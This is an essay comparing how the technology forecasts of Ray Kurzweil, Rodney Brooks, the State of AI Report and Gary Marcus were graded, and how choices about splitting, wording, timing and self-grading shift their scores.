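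The graders disagreed a fair amount. The standard deviation of the grades for each statement, which measures how far they spread around their average, averaged 0.97 across the 105 statements. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, about 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly over all five points of the scale, and 2 if half the graders chose "true" and half "false".

Five statements had a standard deviation of 0 because everyone who graded them chose "false". One was that phone calls in 2019 would routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, projected through displays worn over the eyes. Phone calls in 2019 carried sound or flat video, and hardly anyone owned such a display. "Routinely" is vague, but the prediction is false under any ordinary meaning of the word. Allowing a few extra years would not make it true, since phone calls in 2026 still don't work this way.

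Graders disagreed most (standard deviation 1.7) about the statement that computation would be everywhere, so that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". They could call this true if they were thinking of American universities, or false if they were thinking of poor families or schools in poor countries. Armstrong had told the graders of the 2009 predictions to assume the United States unless Kurzweil said otherwise, but he named no country in his 2020 instructions. Graders also had to decide what counted as "rarely" and who would have to see the lack of a computer as an issue, which more information about schools in 2019 would not have settled.

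Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions includes what looks like the same forecast, worded as "All students have access to computers". Luu marked it as wrong, though true in some places. That grade is fair for Wikipedia's wording, but Kurzweil's own claim was much weaker than "all students".

### How Luu reached 7%

Luu used Wikipedia's list because Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in an article that repeated the 86% figure. Luu retrieved the version of the list from when the article appeared and graded its bulleted predictions as written. Of the 59 predictions Luu rated, four (7%) were correct. With three more items that a grader could arguably include, the result was 7 of 62 (11%).

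Kurzweil had not based his 86% on this list. The list draws on more than one of his books and runs from 1985 to 2019. Only about fifteen of its bullets are for 2009, while about forty are for 2019, and Armstrong's graders also judged the 2019 predictions harshly. Luu's 7% therefore shows that the list did not support Diamandis's claim, but it is not a new score for Kurzweil's 147 predictions.

Luu and Kurzweil do disagree where their lists overlap. Kurzweil predicted computers with high-resolution screens in sizes from rings and pins up to thin books, and he marked the prediction essentially correct. Luu rejected Wikipedia's version because it required all of those sizes and only the book-sized computers existed. They also disagreed about displays that project images into the eyes. Kurzweil said he had never claimed they would be common, and pointed to military and commercial models. Luu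 replied that pilots already had helmet-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialized users were not enough to make the prediction correct.

### Why the grades differ

Kurzweil often put several claims into one sentence. Rennie noticed that Kurzweil tended to attach a doubtful claim to an obviously correct one. For instance, Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery.

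Splitting such sentences can also give odd results. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. Kurzweil then gets one out of two, although the point is for saying that local roads would mostly stay the same. A grader who treats the two parts as one prediction gives him no points.

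Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also hurt a forecaster. The five statements that every grader called false in 2020 all came from a passage about virtual contact between people, so Kurzweil's error about one technology counted as five misses.

Armstrong's first trial shows how much this choice matters when the items are identical. Before recruiting anyone, he graded ten random predictions and found five at least partly true. A reader graded the same ten and accepted only one or two. The reader thought the main reason was that Armstrong gave "weakly true" when most of a prediction held, while the reader required every part to be right, and added that Kurzweil would have scored higher if each sentence had been graded separately.

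If each of Kurzweil's statements had an independent 43% chance of being true and he grouped them in threes, about 8% of the groups (0.43³) would contain no errors. This is close to Luu's 7%, but partly by coincidence, because Luu scored a different list and claims in the same sentence tend to succeed or fail together. Still, a scorer can change the result substantially by choosing what counts as one prediction, so it is best to make that choice before grading.

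Counting nearly correct predictions as successes makes a smaller difference. Without the "weakly true" grades, the volunteers' figure for 2009 falls from 43% to 27%, and the figure for 2019 halves to 12%. Luu would leave these grades out, arguing that any prediction short of true is false as written. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared all the favourable grades with all the unfavourable ones and called Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine".

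A lenient grader may also overlook dates. This helps Kurzweil more than most forecasters, because many of his predictions stay true once they have come true. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would make their own art and music in every field, and Luu marked this wrong. AI now makes both on a large scale, so a grader who ignored the date could reasonably mark it correct.

Kurzweil says that hostile graders misread him, taking "common" to mean universal and "personal computer" to mean what shops sold under that name. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* explained that misreading would lower a score even if graders had no grudge, because a misread prediction is a bit like a random one, and most random predictions about the future are false. The commenter also suggested that graders might not know how far the latest technology had spread, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's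 evidence to see how many changed their minds. The reader who regraded Armstrong's ten predictions changed one verdict after learning that a technology existed.

This argument is sound, but misreading is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 86% of Kurzweil's statements were true as he meant them, the volunteers would have had to misread half of them to arrive at 43%, even if every misread statement was graded false. Kurzweil could also be wrong about the facts. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use, but Rennie cites a market survey that expected them to make up only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and about 6% of the rest of the chip market.

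Kurzweil and Armstrong also disagree about how to grade ambiguous predictions. Kurzweil thinks a prediction is correct if some reasonable interpretation fits the facts. Armstrong told his graders that a prediction is an act of communication, so it fails if readers could not have understood it beforehand. Armstrong's rule seems better for judging whether anyone should have relied on the forecast, because a reader in 1999 could not have known which interpretation would fit.

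Knowing the outcome makes that rule hard to apply. Armstrong warned his volunteers that a line such as "Two mighty towers will fall" seems to refer to the attacks of September 2001 only because we know about them. Psychologists have found that such warnings do little to reduce hindsight bias, so Armstrong's may not have helped much. Kurzweil was exposed to the same bias. Once music players that clip onto a sleeve were on sale, he could easily feel that they were what he had meant by computers in clothing.

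### Judging how hard the predictions were

Hindsight can also make a correct prediction look easier than it was. Armstrong's graders gave their highest accuracy rating for 2019 to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong argued that this was less trivial than it sounds, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. Luu was less impressed by Kurzweil's successes, which included predicting continued economic growth and the wide use of cochlear implants, which continued an existing trend.

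Armstrong and colleagues called the 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they had no baseline and admitted that it is very hard to judge afterwards how obvious the predictions had been. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader recalled reading the book in high school when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the copy. Notes like these from enough readers would show how much better Kurzweil did than his audience.

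Luu compared Kurzweil with other forecasters, taking their names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them by their results. Some made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among those with enough checkable predictions to calculate a percentage, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's 7% was ordinary for the group.

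Luu also wanted examples of good forecasting but found none on the list, so Luu added some from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9, or between 7 and 8 if Luu gave credit for the right direction. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets by his own count, mostly by taking the safe side against people with extreme views. Luu also praised the memos of Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders in the 1990s, although they contained no dated predictions to score.

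Luu admits that choosing people from memory introduces "quite a few potential biases", including survivorship bias, but doubts that this explains Yegge's score, because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. That is a fair answer for Yegge, but the comparison is still uneven. Luu concludes that the good forecasters did better because they knew their subjects deeply, and testing that would also require looking at experts who got things wrong. Luu mentions one of them, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, whose information was as good as Gates's had been a decade earlier and who said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant share of the market.

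## Annual lists graded by their authors: Rodney Brooks and the State of AI Report

Kurzweil scattered his predictions through a book, so graders had to decide years later where one ended and the next began. Two later forecasters avoided this problem by publishing lists of separate predictions. Both choose their own predictions and grade them every year. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner and once directed MIT's AI laboratory, thinks people expect too much of new technology too soon. Nathan Benaich, who has invested in AI companies since 2013, leads the State of AI Report, a yearly survey that ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months.

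### How Brooks's dates work

Brooks posted *My Dated Predictions* on 1 January 2018, with tables on self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

Each of Brooks's predictions has at least one date, written as "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. Some predictions give a window. For instance, Brooks expected the "next big thing" in AI no earlier than 2023 and by 2027.

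When Brooks predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, he is forecasting a delay and does not commit himself to the event ever happening. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. That prediction will be correct if the share is still 8% at the end of 2026, even if it never reaches 30%.

The tables hold 43 predictions with 53 dates. Of these dates, 36 are "no earlier than" and six are "not in my lifetime", so 42 (79%) prove correct if the event doesn't happen within the stated period. This resembles always forecasting "no tornado", but many people in 2018 expected the events to happen sooner, and readers called Brooks a pessimist for predicting delay. Brooks also keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none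 had come true.

Brooks colours each date once he can judge it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) used green for dates he got right, red for those where he was too pessimistic because the event came sooner, and blue for those where he was too optimistic. He used a paler blue for "no earlier than" dates that were technically right but looked far too early in hindsight. By then he had 14 greens and one red.

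The one prediction Brooks marked red was that venture capitalists would not realize until at least 2021 that a start-up needs more than deep learning added to an existing idea. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021), he decided that many of them had already realized this and that he had written the prediction out of frustration. But he had noted in 2018 that nobody would be able to tell exactly when investors changed their minds, so he based the grade on an impression.

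### The January 2026 scorecard

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that after eight years his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He did not give a hit rate. Many of the things he had expected to be slow were even slower. Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US sales in 2025. The head of SpaceX had promised cargo on Mars by 2022 and Brooks had said no earlier than 2026, but the last chance to launch in time for 2026 had passed with nothing sent. Nobody had shown a robot that could carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door.

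Brooks has little to lose by admitting he was too optimistic, because his main argument is that technology takes longer than people think. When an event comes later than even he expected, his score may suffer, but the delay supports his argument. For example, he had predicted that talking assistants able to remember long-term context would be in use in 2025, and he marked this as too optimistic because language models needed a better kind of memory. Chatbots that store notes about a user between conversations were already common by then, so a lenient grader could have counted the prediction as correct.

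Brooks also described how he almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200. At the end of 2017 it was trading at up to $14,377, which seemed insane to him. He left the prediction out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies, and in 2026 he called that a wise decision. But he was less careful in January 2023, when he added some undated "generic predictions" to his scorecard. One was that all existing cryptocurrencies would fade away and lose their remaining value. Another was that large language models might find a niche but their novelty would wear off, though they have since spread far beyond a niche.

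Brooks did not grade these side predictions in his 2026 scorecard. He also left out his January 2024 warning, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), that another "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding, might be just around the corner. No such winter has come. Brooks hedged the warning and gave no dates for any of these forecasts, so he broke no promise by leaving them out. But the tables contain only predictions he chose in 2018, and he made some of his weakest forecasts later.

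The reverse can happen too. The success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised Brooks most. The rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. He had made no specific prediction about it, so the surprise does not affect his score, and readers know of it only because he volunteered it.

Brooks's most debatable success is his prediction that the "next big thing" in AI, something "beyond deep learning", would emerge between 2023 and 2027. A year after ChatGPT appeared, he decided that large language models were it. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. A Hacker News commenter, sashank_1509 (2025), objected that a language model is just deep learning on a larger scale.

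Brooks's own comments support the objection. In January 2022 he saw two or three candidates but held back because they were "all coming out of the now tradition of deep learning". Language models belong to the same tradition, and in 2026 he described them as built on deep learning networks with many more layers. A strict grader would still mark the first half of the window correct, since nothing beyond deep learning arrived before 2023, but would leave the second half open until the end of 2027.

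### Does a taxi with remote helpers drive itself?

Brooks also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of colouring the date red. The category is for cases where something seems to have happened but people are quietly doing part of the work.

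His reason is that Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they are stuck. In 2018 companies were promising cars that needed no such help. Much of the commercial appeal came from not paying a driver, so every remote helper reduces the saving. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much the cars could depend on people. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions.

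Waymo disputes the description. The company told the columnist Hiltzik (2026) that its staff only choose between paths that the car suggests, that the onboard system always keeps control and that a human "cannot tele-operate a Waymo vehicle". Brooks and Waymo mostly agree that people advise the cars, but they disagree about whether a car that takes advice is driverless.

Readers on Hacker News argued over the same point in calvinfo's thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. One accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that in 2024 Waymo drove about 10,000 miles in California for each disengagement. Another replied that a disengagement is a switch to manual control, so remote advice does not count as one. Companies do not publish how often their cars ask for advice, but Brooks reports a belief that it is every few miles. The first reader then accepted that a car needing help every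 10 to 20 minutes would not qualify as self-driving.

A number agreed in advance would have settled this, but Brooks never gave one. sashank_1509 suspected that Brooks would reject even one intervention per 1,000 miles. That is speculation, but the wording of the prediction doesn't rule it out.

Brooks stated the rule long before the San Francisco service began, so the accusation that he invented it to save his prediction is wrong. In January 2019 he wrote that "truly driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". By 2021 he was telling reporters to ask whether a remote person could even set a waypoint for the car. He has not always checked this himself. He called three rides he took in 2022 with Waymo's rival Cruise "truly driverless", and changed his mind after Cruise admitted that people were intervening.

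More damagingly, Brooks changed how he would grade another prediction in mid-2026. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he decided to count services with remote operators for this prediction, because "the world has changed out from under me". The change made the prediction easier to refute, but he was still sure of being right, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in a year.

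Under the same rule, however, the 2032 prediction would be wrong, or nearly so. Brooks's only other defence is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door, which might justify partial credit. He seems to consider the prediction settled, because in mid-2026 he counted six open dates between 2031 and 2045 in that table, and there would be seven if this one were still open.

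Waymo has meanwhile become a substantial business. It had an estimated 1,800 cars in August 2025, served five US cities at the start of 2026, and planned to add five more during the year. Brooks put its annualized revenue at about $350 million. In May 2026, however, the company pulled its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. Someone who relied on Brooks's 2032 date to plan a taxi firm in San Francisco would still have made a serious mistake, whatever Waymo's staff do behind the scenes.

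The same Hacker News reader made a similar complaint about home robots. Brooks had predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would show a robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter. He then declined to count small four-legged robots, partly because they are unsafe around children, although his 2018 prediction did not mention children. Another reader replied that such robots scramble over clutter instead of navigating around it. That is a better reason to exclude them, but Brooks did not give it.

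### Why Brooks retired the tables

Brooks said he dropped the tables in mid-2026 because the remaining dates were getting sparse and many technologies had gone in directions that nobody had expected. Before dropping them, he judged seven more dates before they came due, some about 18 months ahead. Six were "no earlier than" dates, and he marked them all correct. The seventh was a prediction that paying passengers would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. In his post, Brooks introduced it as one of two correct predictions about spaceflight, then conceded that he had been too optimistic.

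The early verdicts are probably right. Electric cars will not more than triple their share of US sales in a few months. But Brooks's record shows the risk of judging predictions before their dates. In January 2023, he thought electric cars might reach 30% of US sales in 2026, a year before the date in his prediction, because sales were growing by 68% a year. If he had judged the prediction then, he might have marked it wrong.

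This leaves 19 open dates, five of them "not in my lifetime". Only two of the 19 are "by" dates, so Brooks will be right about the other 17 if nothing happens. He knows this is generous. He now thinks his predictions of people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but because he wrote "no earlier than", he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. He still plans to mention each remaining prediction when its date arrives, but he has already settled about two thirds of the dates in the first quarter of the record's planned life. A reader who wants the full record in 2040 will have to assemble it from old posts.

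Brooks will also keep reviewing five newer predictions about the decade to 2036, which are less precise. One is that the dexterity of robots in real use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He adds that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so it is hard to imagine what evidence could prove him wrong in 2036.

### The State of AI Report's rules and results

Benaich's team works to a much shorter deadline. It publishes its forecasts each autumn and a year later marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. The accuracy page of the State of AI Report (2026) defines a partial as a forecast that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition" and gives it half a point. The team promises never to edit the wording or quietly revise a verdict. It also tells readers to treat partials with suspicion, because the team is grading its own forecasts.

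By October 2026 the team had graded 69 forecasts.

| Year of forecast | Hits | Partials | Misses | All graded | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 45% |
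| Total | 33 | 13 | 23 | 69 | 57% |

The total is 48% without half credit. A summary of the State of AI Report from before the latest grading lists 53% and 59%, so the team published results that lowered its own score.

The breakdown by topic covers 57 of the 59 forecasts from 2018 to 2024. With half credit, the team scored 75% on industry, 67% each on policy, biology, safety and media, 63% on research, 44% on hardware and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The team explains these differences by saying it understands the technology and the people building it better than it understands governments and dealmakers. That is plausible, but it made only four forecasts each on geopolitics and investment, so changing one verdict from miss to hit would raise either score by 25 points.

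Benaich's team thinks its misses had more to do with timing than with direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Tetlock's experts used the claim that they were only early as an excuse. Benaich's team still counts its prediction as a miss, on the principle that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

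The State of AI Report gives two other explanations. One is that it underestimated how well a good story can attract investors. It had expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off in 2025, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The other is that it sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company, as when it expected Apple's research to speed up the spread of AI that runs on personal devices.

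### Too harsh or too kind?

Some outside readers think the team is hard on itself. The team claimed five hits out of ten for its 2024 list. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Armstrong's co-authors on the Kurzweil paper, said several of the failures were borderline and he would not have objected to a claim of seven or eight. Another reader called the grading "tough but fair" and trusted the team more because of it. One borderline case was the forecast that Europe would at first apply its AI Act more softly than expected. The European Commission did phase in the obligations and rely on a voluntary code, but the team graded the forecast only partially correct.

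Some of the older verdicts are much more lenient. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 with the reasons, so they are easy to check. In 2021 the team forecast that a small image-recognition model would match the accuracy of the best one, 90.88% on a standard test, with a tenth of the parameters. The team marked this a hit, although the model it accepted as proof missed both targets, scoring 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. It also marked a hit for the forecast that AI systems would beat humans in large and rich games, giving as its reason that two research groups had made "progress in this direction".

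The 2023 State of AI Report predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main American chart or Spotify's top hits for 2024. The team marked this as a hit because an earlier song had "already" done it and another had reached number 27 in Germany. The team counted a fourth hit for the forecast that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. As evidence, it cited that OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly raising money and that large cloud companies were designing their own chips. The team admits in a note that it broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds" when grading this forecast, despite the rule against editing.

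Counting all four of these as misses would lower the score with half credit from 57% to 51%. Ó hÉigeartaigh's generous grading would raise the 2024 list's score. The doubtful verdicts therefore change the total by several points, but not enough to turn a mediocre record into a brilliant one or the reverse.

The wording of a more recent forecast may also have changed. The published list has a 2025 forecast that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws "that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS", the US Supreme Court. A reader who copied the forecasts when they first appeared recorded only that Trump would issue "an unconstitutional executive order". The reader may have been paraphrasing. If not, the team made the forecast harder to meet, since a Supreme Court ruling can take years. The team gave itself partial credit because Trump had signed an order against state AI laws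 in December 2025 but the court had not struck it down.

### Grading before the votes are in

The team grades its forecasts in October, whether or not the events have finished. It forecast in 2025 that local opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm and sway some of the 2026 midterm or governors' elections. Benaich published the grades in *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026) on 8 October, before Americans voted on 3 November. The team graded this forecast as partial because opposition had become a campaign issue and critics of data centres had won primaries, and added that the effect on the November results was "unresolved at publication".

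The team defines a partial as a forecast that failed a condition, but this one had not failed any yet. The team leaves open forecasts out of its score, and it could have left this one open for a month. Instead it gave the forecast half a point while information was still missing. On a page about the forecasts that mattered most, the State of AI Report includes this one among those that "anticipated a change" in AI.

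Even if grading had waited for the vote, someone would still have had to show that opposition to data centres changed the result of a particular race. Grading the prediction correct would raise the 2025 list's score from 45% to 50%, and grading it wrong would lower the score to 40%.

In 2023 the team forecast that the authorities would investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the 2024 US election campaign. It graded this before that election too and gave itself a partial, worth half a point, with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time." In the same batch was a forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. That had not happened either, but the team marked it a miss, with the reason "Not quite yet — let's give it another year."

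Brooks has this problem less often, because his dates fall at the end of a calendar year and he grades on 1 January. He did have it in mid-2026, when he judged seven dates before they arrived.

### What self-grading distorts

Brooks and Benaich both avoid one serious selection effect, the omission of embarrassing predictions, because each published his predictions in advance and later graded all of them. They can still be selective when they advertise the results. For example, the three past forecasts in Benaich's 2026 announcement were all hits, though the misses were public.

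A list published in advance is not necessarily typical of what its author believes. Brooks mostly chose forecasts that come true if little changes, while Benaich's team mostly chose forecasts that require a notable change. The team says that forecasting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing", and its results support this. In at least five of its 69 forecasts, the team predicted that something would not happen or would not change much, such as that Nvidia's rivals would fail to dent its position. Four of these were hits and one was a partial hit. The other 64 score 55% when partial hits count as half.

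Having more greens than Benaich has hits therefore doesn't show that Brooks is the better forecaster. Neither published probabilities or a baseline, although outsiders put odds on the ten forecasts from 2025 before anyone knew the outcomes. Brooks's list of executives' promises shows that he did better than the people he was arguing with, but a cautious engineer in 2018 would have too. Benaich's investments are another reason to look at which questions he asks. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) notes that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them.

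The wording has been fairly stable in both lists, and Brooks says that he has never changed his. At least one date differs, however. The 2021 scorecard predicts the first driverless taxi service no earlier than 2022, while later scorecards say no earlier than 2021. This looks like a copying error, and it didn't affect the verdict, because Brooks marked the prediction correct only in January 2022. Fixed wording matters less than it seems to, because its interpretation can still change. Brooks kept the word "driverless" for eight years but ended up using it in two senses.

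Self-grading has its largest effect on such borderline cases. A clear miss leaves little room for self-interest. ASML, a maker of chip-making machines, was worth about $165 billion in October 2022, not the forecast $500 billion, and Benaich's team marked a miss. A half-right forecast leaves more room, and the team's 2025 list has five partials, compared with eight in the previous seven lists combined. The hit rate for the 2025 list is 20% if all its partials count as misses and 70% if they all count as hits. For all 69 forecasts, the range is 48% to 67%.

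One commenter in another Hacker News thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), thought that a credible scorecard should be on an independent forecasting platform. That would remove the self-interest, but someone would still have to decide in advance how much remote help a taxi can have and still count as driverless. Brooks and Benaich do at least publish their original wording and their reasons, which allowed readers to find the verdicts they disagreed with.

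## Gary Marcus: yearly lists and 2,218 claims

Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, regraded Gary Marcus's whole list of predictions for 2024 and gave him 3.25 instead of seven. Marcus had asked for the critique. Readers of Brooks's and Benaich's lists disputed only individual verdicts.

### Seven predictions for 2024

Marcus posted the list on 10 March 2024, about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. In his end-of-year review, he wrote that all seven predictions were "pretty much right on the money", with a "possible asterisk" for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 but did not release until 2025. Habryka gave each prediction a score from 0 to 1.

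| Prediction | Marcus | Habryka | Point at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7-10 GPT-4 level models" | Right | 0.35 | Habryka counted more than 20 |
| "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" | Right, perhaps with an asterisk | 0 | Whether the new reasoning models were a massive advance |
| "Price wars" | Right | 1 | Little, though Marcus set no measure |
| "Very little moat for anyone" | Right | 0.8 | The leading companies had not changed |
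| "No robust solution to hallucinations" | Right | 1 | Nothing |
| "Modest lasting corporate adoption" | Right | 0 | Whether trying AI out counts as adopting it |
| "Modest profits, split 7-10 ways" | Right | 0.1 | Whether Nvidia's profits count |

A moat is an advantage that keeps competitors away, and hallucinations are facts a model makes up. Habryka thought a total of four would also be defensible, but five would be "seriously stretching things".

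### The inversion test

Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which version looked more accurate afterwards. For "price wars", the opposite was that AI companies would not have to keep cutting prices to stay competitive. Writing the opposite makes the grader state what would have counted against the prediction, which is useful when the original is only two words long. But the grader chooses the opposite, and that choice can determine which version looks more accurate.

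For the first prediction, Habryka's opposite was "fewer than 7 or more than 10". He counted over 20 models, from more than ten companies, on a list of those trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4. Marcus replied that only about two such models existed when he wrote, and that people were surprised when he said they would become widespread. Marcus would have won easily if the opposite had been "GPT-4 will have few rivals". One commenter said that "7+" would have earned him the point, but also that people in Habryka's circles had expected dozens of such models since mid-2023 because they had looked at how many chips Nvidia planned to make. The forecast therefore looked bold to Marcus's audience but timid to Habryka's. Still, Marcus chose to set an upper limit, so partial credit seems about right.

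Habryka's opposite of "modest lasting corporate adoption" was more lopsided. He wrote that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history, which leaves out everything between modest and record-breaking. He thought the record-breaking version was plainly true, since every corporation was trying to put AI into its products. Marcus answered that many companies had tried AI and been disappointed with the returns, and that a proof of concept is not adoption. Several commenters agreed with him. Another cited surveys in which firms' use of AI grew by 38% to 78% a year, but use that starts low can grow that fast and still be low. Habryka conceded that no one could tell in December 2024 whether the adoption would last.

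On profits, Marcus accused Habryka of inventing his own definition by including Nvidia. Marcus excluded chip-makers in his review, but his original prediction does not mention them. A commenter thought it obvious that he had meant the companies building models. But Marcus had predicted a modest profit split seven to ten ways, and he wrote in his review that most of those companies had lost money. The prediction was therefore wrong as written, though he was right that the companies would not make large profits.

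Marcus called the critique "incredibly uncharitable" and said that anyone could find fault with almost any set of predictions this way. He wanted a balanced investigation of his record going back to an article he published in 1998. One commenter was surprised to side with Marcus on almost all seven. Others defended Habryka's effort but thought he and Marcus knew such different people that they read the same words differently.

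### Did 2024 bring a massive advance?

The zero for "no massive advance" annoyed Marcus most. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in 2024, but it released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and announced the stronger o3. Habryka thought this was the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the network design that underlies large language models.

Marcus was right if the words in brackets define the prediction, because there was no GPT-5. If they are only an example, the verdict depends on how one judges the reasoning models. One commenter disliked the first reading because Marcus could have been wrong if OpenAI had merely named one of its reasoning models GPT-5. That commenter leaned towards Habryka's reading but would have accepted half credit.

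Marcus said that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent and that his own prediction was risky. Prediction markets from the time partly support this. In January 2024, one market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out before January 2025. Forecasting that number would have earned a Brier score of 0.58, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. But Marcus predicted more broadly that GPT-5 would either not appear or disappoint, which would be wrong only if it came out and impressed people.

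When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Marcus calling it "underwhelming" and a "disappointment", though "not a terrible model". Under his 2024 wording, he would therefore have been right whether or not the model came out in 2024, as long as he also judged whether it was disappointing.

The "possible asterisk" for o3 also understates the difficulty. Even if o3 is excluded because the public could not use it yet, o1 and its more expensive version, o1-pro, remain. Both were on sale by December 2024 and did far better than the previous year's models at science questions, mathematics and competitive programming. One commenter thought that reasoning models failed in basically the same ways as their predecessors, and that OpenAI had released them to distract investors. That opinion was defensible at the time, but it looks much weaker now that the leading models of 2026 reason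 in this way and are enormously better than those of 2024. It is fair to use this later evidence because the prediction was about the size of the advance, not how large it would look that December.

Another commenter offered a version that would have been clearly correct: nobody in 2024 would release a model as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3, with the gain coming from larger-scale training on text. He added that hardly anyone he knew would have disagreed with it.

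The score depends heavily on how the wording is interpreted. A grader who read "7-10" as "at least 7" and treated the absence of GPT-5 as enough to settle the second prediction would raise Habryka's total from 3.25 to 4.9 without disputing any of the facts.

### Which predictions made the list

Marcus had also made predictions about 2024 beyond the seven. In the same review, he suggested partial credit for his forecast that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment, which he called "overstated". He also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had not been sure that OpenAI would raise another big round, and it raised one at a valuation of over $150 billion. His idea that people might one day see OpenAI as the WeWork of AI, after the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed, was still unconfirmed. This review is more candid than most self-grading,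 but the score people quote, "seven out of seven", leaves out the misses he admitted.

The predictions also changed a little when he repeated them. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, Marcus (2025) recalled predicting in March 2024 that it would be hard to reach the level of GPT-5 and that many companies would end up with similar models. This version omitted the range of seven to ten and the phrase "no massive advance", the two details that had been most useful to Habryka.

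### Sixteen out of seventeen

For 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions and sorted them by confidence: seventeen high, six medium and two low. At the end of the year, he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct but did not say which one he had missed.

The table lists sixteen of them in shortened form. "Safe" means that few informed people would have bet against the prediction in January 2025. All of them were due by the end of 2025, so events in 2026 affect how they look now but not whether they came true.

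| Prediction for 2025 | In January 2025 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Disputed, mainly by Elon Musk | Correct |
| No system solves more than 4 of the 10 tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage | Safe | Correct |
| AI models make little or no profit, chip-makers aside | Safe | Correct |
| Little US regulation protects consumers, and much of the world looks to Europe | First half safe | First half correct, second hard to test |
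| AI safety institutes have little legal power | Safe | Correct |
| Generative AI remains unreliable | Safe | Correct, but with no threshold |
| Hallucinations continue | Safe | Correct, and they still happen |
| Reasoning errors continue | Safe | Correct, though models now make far fewer |
| Agents get endless hype but are far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Disputed | Mostly correct for 2025, out of date for programming |
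| No humanoid robot comes close to Rosie, the robot maid of *The Jetsons* | Safe | Correct, and still true |
| OpenAI previews products long before they are solid and widely available | Safe | Probably correct, but vague |
| AI replaces few if any radiologists | Safe | Correct |
| Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities | Safe | Correct, though Waymo has expanded since |
| Copyright lawsuits continue | Safe | Correct |
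| Power use rises, and few companies disclose theirs | Safe | Correct |
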